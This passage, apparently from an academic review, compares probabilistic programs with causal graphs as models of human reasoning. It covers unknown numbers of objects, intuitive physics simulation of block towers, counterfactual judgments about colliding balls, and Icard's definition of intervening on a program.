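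A program can also count too many objects if it mistakes one object for several. Russell reports that in 2002 CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, listed over 120 separate books by him and Peter Norvig, because people had cited their work in many different ways. Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, write a BLOG program for this problem. It creates researchers and publications, chooses a publication for each citation, and then generates the citation's text from the title and the authors' names, with possible errors. Working backward from the text to the publications groups together citations of the same work. On four standard tests, a model of this kind made one-third to one-half as many errors as CiteSeer. It also read each citation more accurately when there were more citations of the same paper, because the same title and authors had to account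 for all of them.

We can draw this program as a graph, but not as a fixed one. The text of a citation could depend on the title of any publication, so its node has infinitely many arrows leading into it. In *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks*, Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) label each arrow with the condition under which it is active. Once we know which publication a citation refers to, only the arrow from that publication's title is active.

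A program also has to keep an object's properties the same each time it refers to that object. In the language that Goodman and colleagues use, a function that picks Bob's eye colour at random might return blue at one point in a run and brown at another. An operator called `mem` prevents this by storing the first colour picked for each person and returning it from then on.

### Do people leave room for objects they haven't seen?

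A fixed graph can imitate some reasoning about an unknown number of objects if it includes spare nodes, each with a variable for whether its object exists. Milch and Russell point out that the modeler then has to list every object that might exist and make sure that the ones that don't exist affect nothing. For any experiment on people, we can ask whether a graph with a few spare nodes would explain the results as well as a probabilistic program would.

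Xu and Carey (1996) used displays that showed only one object at a time to study whether infants can infer how many there are in total. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (Xu, Carey and Welch, 1999) studied whether adults and infants aged 10 and 12 months could use their knowledge of ducks and cars to tell that a toy duck on top of a toy car was two objects. This second task is a good test of whether knowledge about kinds of things guides counting, but it never involves more than two objects, so a causal graph with two nodes would explain success as well as a program would.

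Kemp and colleagues' experiments with adults are more informative. Their model is a short BLOG-style program. It first samples the number of balls in an urn, n, with probability proportional to 1/n, up to a maximum of 1,000. It then colours the balls white or grey and repeatedly draws a ball and returns it to the urn.

In the first experiment, twelve adults watched a robotic arm on a computer screen do the same. Each ball had a serial number that showed only under ultraviolet light. In one condition the light revealed the same ball on every draw, and in another it revealed a different ball each time. From the second draw on, before seeing the serial number, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the ball was to be the first one again, and how likely it was to be one they had never seen.

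The program's predictions are easy to calculate if we leave out the colours.

| Draws so far | Same ball every time: chance that the next is that ball | Different balls every time: chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 2 | 73% | 85% |
| 3 | 90% | 88% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% |

Participants' ratings also rose in both conditions. Those who kept seeing the same ball concluded that the urn held few balls, while those who kept seeing different balls concluded that it held many, including some they had never seen. Kemp and colleagues compare this to predicting which tie a coworker will wear. If he has worn the same tie to four formal dinners, we expect to see it at the fifth, but if he has worn a different tie each time, we expect another new one.

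Two established statistical models, the Dirichlet process and the Pitman-Yor process, fail to predict this pattern. In the Dirichlet process, the chance of drawing a new ball depends only on how many draws there have been. With a typical setting, it falls from 1/2 after one draw to 1/5 after four, whether the four draws showed one ball or four different ones. In the Pitman-Yor process, the chance also depends on how many different balls have appeared, but no setting makes it rise as participants' ratings did. Both models assume an infinite supply of balls, so neither can represent someone who learns that the urn holds only a few.

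A graph with only a few spare nodes also fails to match people's judgments. If it has room for six balls, at most two remain unseen after four different balls have been drawn, so the chance that the next is new cannot exceed one in three. If we cut off Kemp and colleagues' starting probabilities at six balls, the chance of a new ball falls from 39% after the first draw to 21% after the fourth, whereas participants became more confident that the next ball would be new. A graph with a thousand spare nodes would match the program exactly, because the program also stops at a thousand balls. The experiment therefore shows that people allow for many unseen objects, but not that they allow for an unlimited number.

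The program also fits people's judgments poorly when the evidence is weak. In three other conditions, which gave less informative evidence about the number of balls, the program predicts that larger numbers will seem less likely. Most participants instead gave the same rating to all thirteen options, from "exactly 1" to "more than 12". Kemp and colleagues interpret this as a general wish to express uncertainty.

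The second experiment, with the same twelve people, tested whether unidentified balls still affect the count. In one condition, half the draws were white and half were grey, and the light showed that every white draw was the same ball, so there was probably one grey ball as well. In another condition, grey draws were three times as common as white ones, which suggests about three grey balls. Participants' estimates of the total were higher in the second condition, as predicted, though the program did not predict the most common answer. A fixed causal graph with a dozen nodes would be enough to explain these estimates.

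A third experiment tested whether the number of objects people think they have seen affects what they learn about a category. Forty adults saw eight draws of a "Kwiba egg", all the same size. The other draws led one group to think that the urn held about four eggs, and a second group to think that they were seeing the same egg repeatedly. Eight views of one egg are poor evidence about how much Kwiba eggs vary, so the second group should have accepted a wider range of sizes. They did, but the difference was small and only marginally significant (p < 0.1 on a one-sided test). Even if the effect is real, a graph with four nodes for eggs could explain it.

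In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) consider it well established that human reasoning is open-universe, citing a 2012 paper by Kemp. They want to use a single model to also answer what would have happened if there had been five more aircraft. To do that, they must first define intervention on a program. The urn results support a weaker claim about people than the one Ibeling and Icard accept, because a large enough fixed graph could produce the same answers.

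### Hidden objects as causes

The balls that participants never saw had no effect on anything they did see, but unseen objects often matter because they affect what people can observe. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from observations of Uranus before anyone had identified Neptune as a planet. Russell notes that a tracking program can make this kind of inference only if one object's path can depend on another's. In the radar program above, an aircraft that the radar misses has no effect on the data. If aircraft had to steer around each other, an unexplained turn by a detected aircraft would be evidence of an undetected one.

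People make similar inferences when they follow someone's gaze and conclude that something must be behind the sofa. Kemp and colleagues mention this case and Neptune as compelling examples that simple statistical models like theirs don't cover, and add that psychologists have paid relatively little attention to how people discover unobserved objects. There is therefore less direct evidence about hidden causes than about hidden balls.

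A fixed causal graph can represent Neptune with a single spare node once somebody has thought of the planet. To include Neptune in advance, the graph would need arrows from the spare node to every known planet, with strengths that depend on the new planet's mass and position. These arrows would repeat the law of gravity for an unseen object. A program states the law once for any pair of planets, and the law applies to a new planet as soon as a number statement creates one. The graph and the program could make the same predictions, so the argument is about how much a person would have to store, and an experiment that tests only predictions could not settle it.

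### Why unknown objects make inference expensive

The number of possible worlds grows quickly when the number of objects can vary. Russell describes a burglar-alarm program with one to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each. Every region either has an earthquake or doesn't, and every house may have a burglary, an alarm, both or neither. This gives 317,680,374 possible worlds. The number of ways to group sightings by object also grows quickly, reaching 115,975 for ten sightings.

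Programs therefore usually search the possibilities instead of listing them. A common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one world that fits the evidence, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the two worlds are. In the long run it spends more time in more probable worlds, so the share of time it spends in worlds with three aircraft estimates the probability that there are three. For citations, a change can split one publication into two or merge two into one. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2012) reports that an earlier system with such changes recovered between 93% and 97% of the groups of matching citations exactly.

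A complete world contains far more detail than any question needs. It includes the titles of publications that nobody cites. In the full radar program, it also includes the position of every aircraft at every future moment, which would take infinite memory to store. Milch and Russell's method uses partial worlds, which leave the irrelevant variables blank. They prove that the answers still converge to the correct ones if the partial worlds don't overlap, together cover every world that fits the evidence, and each determine the answer to the question.

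Interchangeable objects also slow the search for explanations. Suppose that two blips, B1 and B2, come from two of three aircraft. If the program numbers the aircraft, B1 can come from any of the three and B2 from either of the other two, which makes six explanations. These differ only in how the aircraft are numbered, which is arbitrary. For ten blips and twelve aircraft, there are 239,500,800 such explanations. A search that treats them as different can waste time switching between equivalent explanations. Milch and Russell's method removes the numbers and uses a formula to account for how many numbered worlds each unnumbered one represents.

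*Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, Braz and colleagues, 2012) describes general-purpose methods for open-universe models as far less efficient than methods for more restricted models, even with these improvements. Two years later, Russell still considered them too slow for most practical uses without a search procedure designed for the problem. With such a procedure, the results can be very good. NET-VISA, which looks for earthquakes and secret nuclear tests, has to infer an unknown number of events from detections, 90% of which are false alarms. It missed 11.1% of events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, while the United Nations' automated system missed 27.4%.

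Kemp and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing small urns and summing over every possible world, and they make no claim about how people reach similar answers. A person at a party with forty guests can't be comparing every way of sorting forty glimpses into individuals. People may keep only one or two groupings in mind and revise them when something doesn't fit, for example when a man who looks like someone they met earlier introduces himself as that man's twin.

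## Do people predict physical events by running a simulation?

Understanding a physical scene involves knowing how objects push, support and block one another, as well as which objects are present. Someone who sees a stack of plates leaning over a sink can tell that it will probably fall, roughly which way, and that a heavy pan on top would make a fall more likely. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people make these judgments with an intuitive physics engine, which runs approximate, noisy simulations of objects and forces. The name comes from the software that computes how objects fall and collide in video games.

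### How the engine works

The engine needs an estimate of where the objects are, rules for how they move, and a question to answer. For a tower of blocks, the procedure looks like this:

```
repeat for each run:
    shift every block slightly from where it seems to be
    choose a small random push
    for each short time step:
        apply gravity, friction and the push
        find the blocks that collide and make them bounce or stop
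        update the speed and position of every block
    record the share of blocks that fell
answer = average share over all runs
```

This is a probabilistic program, and each run gives one possible future. The random shifts represent uncertainty about what the person sees, and the random push represents a breeze or a bump that might disturb the tower. The engine applies simple rules repeatedly over short intervals, whereas a physicist might try to solve equations for the whole motion at once.

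The random shifts matter most when a tower is delicately balanced. A block on the edge of a table falls if its centre is past the edge. If the centre is inside the edge by 5% of the block's width, the block stays put. But if the observer's error about its position has a standard deviation of 20% of the width, the centre will be past the edge in about 40% of runs. A tower with four contacts this delicate stands only if all four hold, which happens in just 13% of runs if the errors are independent. The engine therefore predicts that the tower will fall even though it is stable. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that this is why balanced stones look as though they are about to topple.

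The engine can use the same runs to judge which way the tower will fall, by averaging the final positions of the fallen blocks instead of counting them. If some of the blocks are made of lead, it changes their mass and runs again.

### Testing the engine on block towers

In the first of Battaglia and colleagues' experiments, thirteen people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. They rated every tower six times, and after each rating they saw whether it fell. Their ratings did not improve with practice, and a second group that never saw the outcomes gave almost the same average ratings. The experiment therefore seems to have measured knowledge people already had.

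The engine's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with no uncertainty, which simulated each tower exactly as it was, had a correlation of only 0.64. People's judgments matched the exact simulation 66% of the time on whether a tower would fall. People rated one delicately balanced but stable tower among the most likely to fall, as the noisy engine had predicted.

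The later experiments changed the question or the scene. In two of them, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and colour showed which blocks were heavier. In the last experiment, participants imagined someone bumping a table with red and yellow blocks on it, and judged which colour would mostly end up on the floor. Some tables had raised barriers along their edges.

| Question | Full engine | Engine with something left out |
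|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 without uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 without uncertainty |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 ignoring mass |
| Which way will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 ignoring mass |
| Which colour will fall off, after a bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 ignoring barriers |
| Which colour will fall off, after a bump from a known side? | 0.86 | 0.64 ignoring barriers |

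In the first experiment, the model had only two adjustable settings, the size of the position errors and the size of the random push. Battaglia and colleagues chose the values that best fitted people's ratings, then kept them for the question about direction, which makes the second result a stronger test than the first. The average direction people chose was within 45 degrees of the engine's for 89% of towers. The experiments on mass needed one new setting, the ratio of the heavy blocks' mass to the light blocks' mass. The best-fitting ratio was 8, close to the true ratio of 10.

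One comparison in the final experiment was less clear. When participants knew which side the bump would come from, an engine that ignored this information still reached 0.82, and the difference from 0.86 could easily be due to chance.

Could people be making these judgments without simulating anything? Battaglia and colleagues tested a model that combined features of the initial scene, such as the number, height and position of the blocks. It predicted people's ratings less well than the engine in every experiment, and in a follow-up where all the towers had the same height. This comparison is also the nearest that the study comes to testing a small causal graph. Someone who judged towers by their height and overhang could be using a graph like this one:

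```
Height → Falls ← Overhang
```

The graph can predict that a tall tower with a large overhang will fall, but it needs another node to predict which way. It also makes the same prediction for two towers of the same shape, even if the heavy blocks are in different places. Battaglia and colleagues included pairs of this kind, and the differences in people's ratings within pairs had a correlation of 0.73 with the differences in the engine's. A node for the weight of the overhanging blocks might reproduce some of this. But the graph would keep needing new nodes as the questions changed, while the engine used the same rules for all of them.

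Together, the five experiments favour a simulator over a small qualitative graph. No single experiment is decisive, since a better choice of features might have matched the engine on any one task. The towers were also unusually hard to judge. Battaglia and colleagues point out that most things people see are clearly stable or clearly not, so an exact simulation would match everyday judgments better than it matched judgments of these towers. A few simple features might also match everyday judgments better.

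Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people base each judgment on roughly three to seven simulation runs, by comparing the variation in people's ratings of the same tower with the variation in the engine's. Answers vary less when each one averages more runs. If a tower falls in 70% of runs, someone who bases each answer on a single run will answer 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. With five runs the standard deviation shrinks to 20 points, and with a hundred to fewer than 5. The estimate assumes that the variation in people's ratings comes from simulation and not from, say, inconsistent use of the rating scale.

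### Shortcuts from video games

A video game can take shortcuts in simulating physics because it has to look right and respond to the player in real time, but doesn't have to be accurate. In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) propose that minds face similar demands and may use similar shortcuts. If so, people should make mistakes that reflect those shortcuts.

One shortcut is to store two versions of each object, a detailed shape for drawing it and a crude one for working out how it moves. The crude version is often a box that encloses the object. For example, suppose an L-shaped block lies partly on a table. Its upright is one unit wide and three tall, and its foot extends two more units along the bottom. The table starts 1.3 units in from the upright's outer side, so the upright hangs over the floor.

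```
 ##
 ##
 ######
   =======  table
```

The block's centre of mass is 1.1 units in, so it isn't above the table and the block falls. An engine that replaced the block with a solid box three units wide would put the centre at 1.5 units and wrongly predict that the block will stay on the table. According to Ullman and colleagues, infants younger than about twelve and a half months make this mistake with L-shaped objects.

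Adults make similar mistakes. A toy bird that balances on the tip of its beak looks as though it should fall, and a roly-poly toy looks as though it should stay on its side. People would expect this if they assumed each toy's weight was spread evenly through a simple outline of its shape. People also expect a hoop and a solid disc to roll down a slope at the same speed, but a thin hoop takes about 15% longer because all its mass is at the rim.

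Tracking crude shapes might explain another finding about infants. When a toy duck and then a toy truck appear from behind a single screen, one-year-olds are surprised if the screen comes down and only one toy is there. Ten-month-olds are not, even though they can tell a duck from a truck. Ullman and colleagues suggest that ten-month-olds track the toys' crude shapes, which are alike. If so, a change from a solid to a liquid should be easier to notice, and the researchers report that young children whose memory was under strain noticed when a toy duck became goo but not when a toy car became a shoe.

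A second shortcut is to let objects "sleep". The engine doesn't calculate anything for an object at rest until something hits it or removes its support. When a moving billiard ball hits a stationary one, people usually say that the first ball made the second move, and rarely that the second made the first stop. Newton's laws apply to both balls in the same way, but in a game engine the collision wakes only the second ball, which gives them different roles.

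These explanations are attractive because they connect many separate findings, but most of them came after the findings they explain. Game engines use many shortcuts, which vary from engine to engine, so researchers have many to choose from when explaining a mistake. The case would be stronger if researchers fixed a set of shortcuts first and used it to predict illusions that nobody had yet looked for. Ullman and colleagues themselves describe the game engine as a working hypothesis and don't expect every part of it to have a counterpart in the mind.

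### Running the scene again without one ball

People use their knowledge of physics to judge what caused past events as well as to predict future ones. In football, a defender who deflects a shot into the net has scored an own goal only if the ball was not already going in. To apply this rule, a referee has to decide where the ball would have gone without the defender.

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) argue that people judge causes in general this way. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B then rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused B to go through, the model starts from what happened, removes A, and simulates where B would have gone. From the moment the balls would have collided, it adds small random changes to B's direction, because nobody saw what B would have done. It then repeats the simulation.

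```
P(A caused the outcome) =
    P(the outcome would have been different | what happened, A removed)
```

If B misses the gate in three out of four simulations, the model is 75% sure that A caused it to go through.

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, reviews the evidence for this model. In one study, some people judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate, and others judged whether B would have missed without A. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96 across 18 video clips.

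The collisions themselves also differed between clips, so this close match doesn't show that people need counterfactuals. In another theory, the force dynamics model, people judge causes from the directions of the forces that were actually present. To test between the theories, Gerstenberg and colleagues made pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In one pair, A knocked B off course and B missed the gate. Something would have blocked B's original path anyway in the first clip, but the path was clear in the second. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average agreement that A had prevented B from going through was about 9 for the first clip and about 90 for the second. The forces were identical, so a theory based only on forces cannot explain the difference.

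A small causal graph can explain it, but only with help. We could describe each clip with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether A was there and one for whether B went through:

```
Clip with a blocked path:   B goes through = no
Clip with a clear path:     B goes through = yes if A is absent, otherwise no
```

Both equations give the right counterfactual, but choosing the equation for a clip requires knowing where B would have gone. A person who sees a clip for the first time can't have stored its equation in advance. With the simulator, the researchers can find out where B would have gone by removing one ball and running the same rules again. The model therefore needs an operation on objects as well as on variables, though defining that operation for programs in general takes more work.

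### Where people look

If people imagine B's path without A, their eyes might follow it. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they watched 18 clips twice each. Ten people judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. Ten judged whether B would have gone through without A. The other ten judged only how close B came to the middle of the gate or how far it missed by.

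The researchers counted quick eye movements, called saccades, that landed near the path B would have taken without A. These made up 23% of saccades for people judging causes, 22% for people judging what would have happened, and 6% for people judging the outcome. Nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to the people judging causes, who also looked at the imagined path more often when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. The model predicted the causal judgments best for the people who looked there most, but this last result is tentative because the group had ten people.

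The count included only saccades made before the balls collided, when people were imagining a possible future and not yet an alternative past. Gerstenberg and colleagues argue that this is still counterfactual simulation, since looking ahead may be the best way to prepare for the question. Their reply is reasonable, but the eye movements alone can't confirm that people mentally went back and changed the past.

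It is also unclear how much physics these experiments involve. The simulation of B's path had a correlation of 0.92 with people's counterfactual ratings, after the researchers chose the amount of noise that fit best. But a ball with nothing in its way rolls in a straight line, and extending a line doesn't require a physics engine. The eye movements are good evidence that people imagine positions in space, which the graph with two yes-or-no variables doesn't contain, but weaker evidence that people simulate forces and collisions.

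### More than one kind of cause

Scenes with three balls are a harder test of the simulator. In one, ball A hits ball B, which then hits ball E and sends it through the gate. B made no difference to whether E went through, because without B, A would have hit E and sent it through itself. People still said that B was fairly responsible.

Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this by adding a second test. The model moves B's starting position slightly, instead of removing B, and checks whether E goes through at a slightly different time or place. It does, so B affected how the outcome came about. People gave a low rating in another scene, where B affected whether E went through the gate but not how. B knocked A out of the way before A could block E, and E rolled through untouched. Without B, E would have missed the gate.

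A graph with a yes-or-no node for each ball can't represent a small nudge to a ball, which gives the detailed simulator an advantage. However, the final rating is a weighted combination of the two tests, and the weights differ from person to person. The combination fails in a simple case. When A knocks a ball through the gate just before B would have, people are completely sure that A was the cause. The model should give A a lower rating, because the ball would have gone through anyway. Gerstenberg accepts that this remains a problem.

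Removing objects works for some other questions too. *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applied the model to judgments about physical support. People judged how responsible one block in a pile was for the others staying on the table. The model removes that block and simulates which of the others would fall. When something happened because another event didn't, such as A failing to hit B, the model adds the missing collision instead.

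The same approach extends to reasoning about other minds if a planning program replaces the physics engine. In one experiment Gerstenberg describes, a blue character moved a block so that a red one could reach a star in time. People thought blue was much less responsible for red's success when red could have used a gap in the wall instead, even though both characters acted exactly as they did when there was no gap. Judgments also depended on what blue seemed to intend, so the model needs to account for motives as well as simulate what would have happened without blue.

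Evidence from children is harder to reconcile with the idea that causal judgments depend on counterfactuals. In the blicket experiments, three- and four-year-olds could tell which block made the machine play music. But children pass tests that strictly require counterfactual reasoning only at about six or seven. One such test asks what would have happened without one event when another was enough to produce the same outcome. The gap may be partly because young children find phrases like "what would have happened if" hard to follow, and partly because learning what blocks generally do is different from judging what caused one particular event. The model is meant to explain only judgments about particular events.

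### The engine as a graph

We could also write the engine as a causal graph. The graph would have variables for each block's position and speed at every time step, and a variable for whether each pair of blocks is touching. The positions determine which blocks touch, and the contacts help determine how the blocks move next.

```
positions now → contacts now → speeds next → positions next
```

Each block's speed also depends on its previous speed, and its position on its previous position. Ten blocks form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that could touch at each time step, not counting contacts with the ground, so a simulation of 100 steps needs 4,500 contact variables. Nearly all of these variables have no effect in any one run. If the blocks stand in a single column, only 9 of the 45 pairs touch before the tower falls, and almost none touch once the blocks scatter.

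| Objects | Possible contacts per step | Contact variables for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 20 | 190 | 19,000 |
| 40 | 780 | 78,000 |

As with gravity in the Neptune example, the program states its collision rule once, while the graph needs a copy for every pair, here at every step. If we add an eleventh block, the program can stay as it is, but the graph gains 1,000 contact variables. It also stops after 100 steps, even if the blocks are still moving. (If time is continuous, there are no steps to count and a graph needs a different construction.)

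The large graph would still make the same predictions as the program, so the tower experiments can't distinguish between them, however well the engine fits the results. The experiments are evidence against the small graph of height and overhang, which leaves out the calculation.

The amount of computation required is also a reason to doubt that people run such an engine. Deciding whether a tower looks safe would mean checking 22,500 possible contacts over five runs of 100 steps. The engine can reduce this work considerably by letting objects at rest "sleep", which means skipping pairs in which neither object is moving. If only one object in a group of 40 is moving, the engine checks it against the other 39 and ignores the remaining 741 pairs. But this saving disappears when everything moves at once, as in a collapsing tower.

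### Predictions that need no simulation

Suppose somebody carries a sealed jar of sand across town. Few people would hesitate to say that the sand will still be in the jar when it arrives, and nobody would need to know the shape of the jar, the number of grains or every turn of the journey. A simulator would need all of these details as inputs, and would then have to track each grain as it bounced around.

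A small qualitative graph works well for predicting that when a sealed jar moves, its contents move with it. Ullman and colleagues accept that people reason like this in some cases, and point out that even young infants distinguish an object inside a container from one hidden behind it. They suggest that game engines could use the same idea. When a box with a ball in it moves, a program can update the ball's position along with the box's without simulating the ball's motion inside the box.

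They also list things that people simulate badly, such as wheels and other spinning objects. If somebody suggests a hidden object that attracts or repels others, people can judge fairly well whether it would explain the path of a moving object, but they have more trouble coming up with it themselves. Any simulator has this limit on its own, because it tests an explanation that it already has. The causal grammars described earlier have an advantage here, since their rules indicate what kind of hidden cause to look for.

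Battaglia and colleagues likewise found signs that people switch to simpler rules when a simulation would take too long or need too much precision. So defenders and critics of the simulation account agree that people do not simulate everything, but disagree about how much simulation explains.

A rival view is that people predict physical events mostly by applying learned rules. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes this as a long-standing theory in research on child development. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table learns a rule and applies it to a half-supported plate. A rule tied to cups and plates wouldn't help much with a tower of ten randomly stacked blocks. But *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they described physical behaviour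 that occurs in many situations.

The simulation and rule-based theories are hard to tell apart when the rules are general. Someone who repeatedly applies rules like "unsupported objects fall" and "moving objects push what they hit" to an imagined scene is running a rough simulation. The theories differ more clearly in whether the person works through the intermediate stages. A simulator has to move a ball past the middle of its path before it reaches the end, so longer motions should generally take longer to judge. If people instead use a rule that goes straight from the starting scene to the answer, there is no reason to expect this.

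### Judging two events as likelier than one

Another objection is that people make errors that a simulator should not make. Suppose a ball drops towards a ledge. It cannot be more likely to hit the ledge and then land on the right than to land on the right at all, because every simulated run in which both things happen is also a run in which the ball lands on the right. Yet Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found that people who watched physical scenes often rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which psychologists call a conjunction error.

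Running only a few simulations can't explain why people's average ratings show this error. Suppose the ball lands on the right 50% of the time, and hits the ledge and lands on the right 40% of the time. A person who uses five fresh runs for each question will rate the two events together higher than landing on the right alone 26% of the time, lower 50% of the time, and the same 24% of the time. Individual answers would often show the error, but the average ratings would still be in the right order.

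In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) suggest instead that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. A question that mentions the ledge makes it relevant, but people asked where the ball lands may leave the ledge out of their simulation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the error. Suppose that with the ledge in place, the ball lands on the right 82% of the time, and 80% of the time it both hits the ledge and lands on the right. Without the ledge, it lands on the right only 10% of the time. Suppose also that people leave out the ledge in half their simulations unless the question mentions it.

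| Question | Correct answer | Answer from partial simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Will the ball land on the right? | 82% | 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 10% = 46% |
| Will it hit the ledge and land on the right? | 80% | 80% |

The person applies correct physics in every run. The two answers conflict because they come from different scenes, one of which sometimes has no ledge.

People could make this error and still be running a physics engine if they simulate only some of the objects. But this explanation has the same weakness as the hidden causes that might explain Markov violations, because a researcher can usually find an ignored object after seeing the mistake. Researchers could test it by drawing attention to the ledge without mentioning it in the question, for example by making it flash. This should reduce the error if people had left the ledge out of their simulation, but should matter less if they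 rated the longer description higher because it made a more convincing story.

Conjunction errors also don't help us choose between a program and a graph. Someone who used a graph with a node for the ledge, and dropped that node when the question didn't mention the ledge, would give the same answers as the person described in the table. With either formalism, we still have to explain how people decide what to leave out.

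### How many objects can people simulate at once?

Ullman and colleagues note that adults predicting how a set of gears or pulleys will move often seem to work through it one piece at a time. The researchers take this as support for sleeping objects, where each piece is left out of the simulation until the previous one sets it moving. But it also suggests that people may not be able to imagine many objects moving at once. This affects how we should read the tower experiments, because the engine that fitted people's ratings moved ten blocks together, with all their collisions, until the tower had collapsed.

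People might not need to simulate the whole collapse to judge whether a tower will fall. They could often imagine just the first few moments and notice that a block has started to tip. The direction of the tip would usually also show which way the tower will fall. A person who simulated one or two blocks for a fraction of a second could therefore give the same answers to both questions as a full physics simulation, with far less computation.

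The table with barriers is harder to explain this way. Whether a block falls off depends on what it hits after it starts to slide, and the engine's match with people's ratings dropped from 0.89 to 0.68 when it left out the barriers. A rule such as "blocks behind a barrier stay on the table" might explain part of that drop. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the full engine with one that moves only a few blocks and with a small graph that includes the barriers. They would need to use scenes where a block slides past one barrier and is stopped by another.

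## What does it mean to intervene on a program?

Removing a billiard ball and running the scene again is an intervention on a program. This intervention is easy to describe because the ball is either on the table or not. Other changes are harder to specify because their effects can depend on when in the run they happen. For example, a program can set the same variable several times, or read it before setting it.

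### Holding variables fixed

*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines intervention for any program. A program starts with some values for its variables, changes them step by step, and stops. To intervene, we choose some variables and give them new values before the program starts. We then run it as usual, except that any instruction to change one of the chosen variables has no effect. The final values of the other variables are what would have happened under the intervention.

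An intervention on an SCM replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Unlike an intervention on a program, it does not interfere with a run, because we solve an SCM by finding values that satisfy all its equations at once.

For the five-line program about the frozen pipe, both methods give the same answer. When `heating` is held at false, the third line has no effect, and the pipe freezes with probability 40%, as in the graph. The methods can disagree when a program reads a variable before setting it, because holding the variable changes what the earlier line reads.

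### Alf, Bea and Cam

Icard illustrates this with two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each would help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other were already helping. When they hear that Alf is in trouble, each looks to see whether the other is on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes without looking again.

```
1  if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1     Bea doesn't see Cam, so she decides to go
2  if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1     Cam doesn't see Bea, and decides to go
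3  B := D                             Bea goes if she decided to
4  C := E                             Cam goes after deciding to
```

A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, and every variable starts at 0. Here is what each line does under two interventions.

| Line | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| 2 | E becomes 1 | E stays 0, because B is already 1 |
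| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home. Icard suggests that both statements are intuitively true of the story, but he doesn't test whether people agree.

Together, the two statements break composition, the rule that if A would lead to both B and C, then A and B together would lead to C. Under this rule, making sure of something that was going to happen anyway should not change anything else.

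Every SCM of the kind described earlier obeys composition. Suppose that when we set A to 1, the solution includes B = 1 and C = 1. If we also set B to 1, we replace its equation with B = 1. The old solution satisfies this equation and the others, which haven't changed, so it is still a solution. These SCMs compute their variables in a fixed order, so they have only one solution, and C must still be 1.

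The four lines about Alf don't form such an SCM, because their dependencies form a cycle: B depends on D, D on C, C on E, and E on B. If we read them as equations anyway, with A = 1, they imply that Bea goes exactly when Cam doesn't. There are two solutions, and neither has both neighbours going. The program reaches a different result because line 2 uses the value that B had before Bea set off.

Composition also holds in the older philosophical theories that Icard discusses, which judge a counterfactual by the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Under those theories and in SCMs, both statements about Alf can be true only if we separate the moment when Cam looks from the moment when Bea goes.

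### Which rules do all programs obey?

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, worked out which rules about "if" hold for every program. Apart from ordinary logic, there are only two:

- If A were true, A would be true.
- If A would make B true, and would also make it true that B implies C, then A would make C true.

Each rule is about what follows from a single supposition, so knowing what would happen if Alf were in trouble doesn't help us work out what would happen if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going. Ibeling and Icard prove that the two rules are complete, meaning that any rule that doesn't follow from them fails for some program. Programs that always stop obey one extra rule, and programs that can end in only one way obey another, but these rules are also about single suppositions.

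The proof relies on the fact that a program can detect whether someone is holding a variable fixed by trying to flip it and checking whether it changed. The program can then follow separate instructions for each combination of fixed variables. Given a list of statements such as "if A, then B and C" and "if A and B, then not C", we can make them all true by writing a program with one branch for each supposition. This works unless the list contradicts itself about a single supposition.

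Such a program is a list of answers, and nobody would call it a theory. But a physics engine applies the same collision rules whether or not somebody has fixed the position of a block. The proof therefore shows that little follows from the claim that an intuitive theory is a program, unless we also specify the kind of program. It doesn't show that people's beliefs about different suppositions are unconnected.

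### Does adding time restore the rule?

One reply to the Alf example is that "Bea is going" is ambiguous. It could mean that she is already on her way when Cam looks, or that she sets off afterwards. We can give each meaning its own variable, B0 and B1, and do the same for Cam.

```
D  = 1 if A = 1 and C0 = 0, otherwise 0
E  = 1 if A = 1 and B0 = 0, otherwise 0
B1 = D
C1 = E
```

This is an ordinary SCM. If Alf is in trouble, B1 and C1 are both 1, and holding B1 at 1 as well changes nothing, as composition requires. Holding B0 at 1 keeps Cam at home, but this doesn't violate composition, because B0 wasn't 1 as a result of Alf being in trouble.

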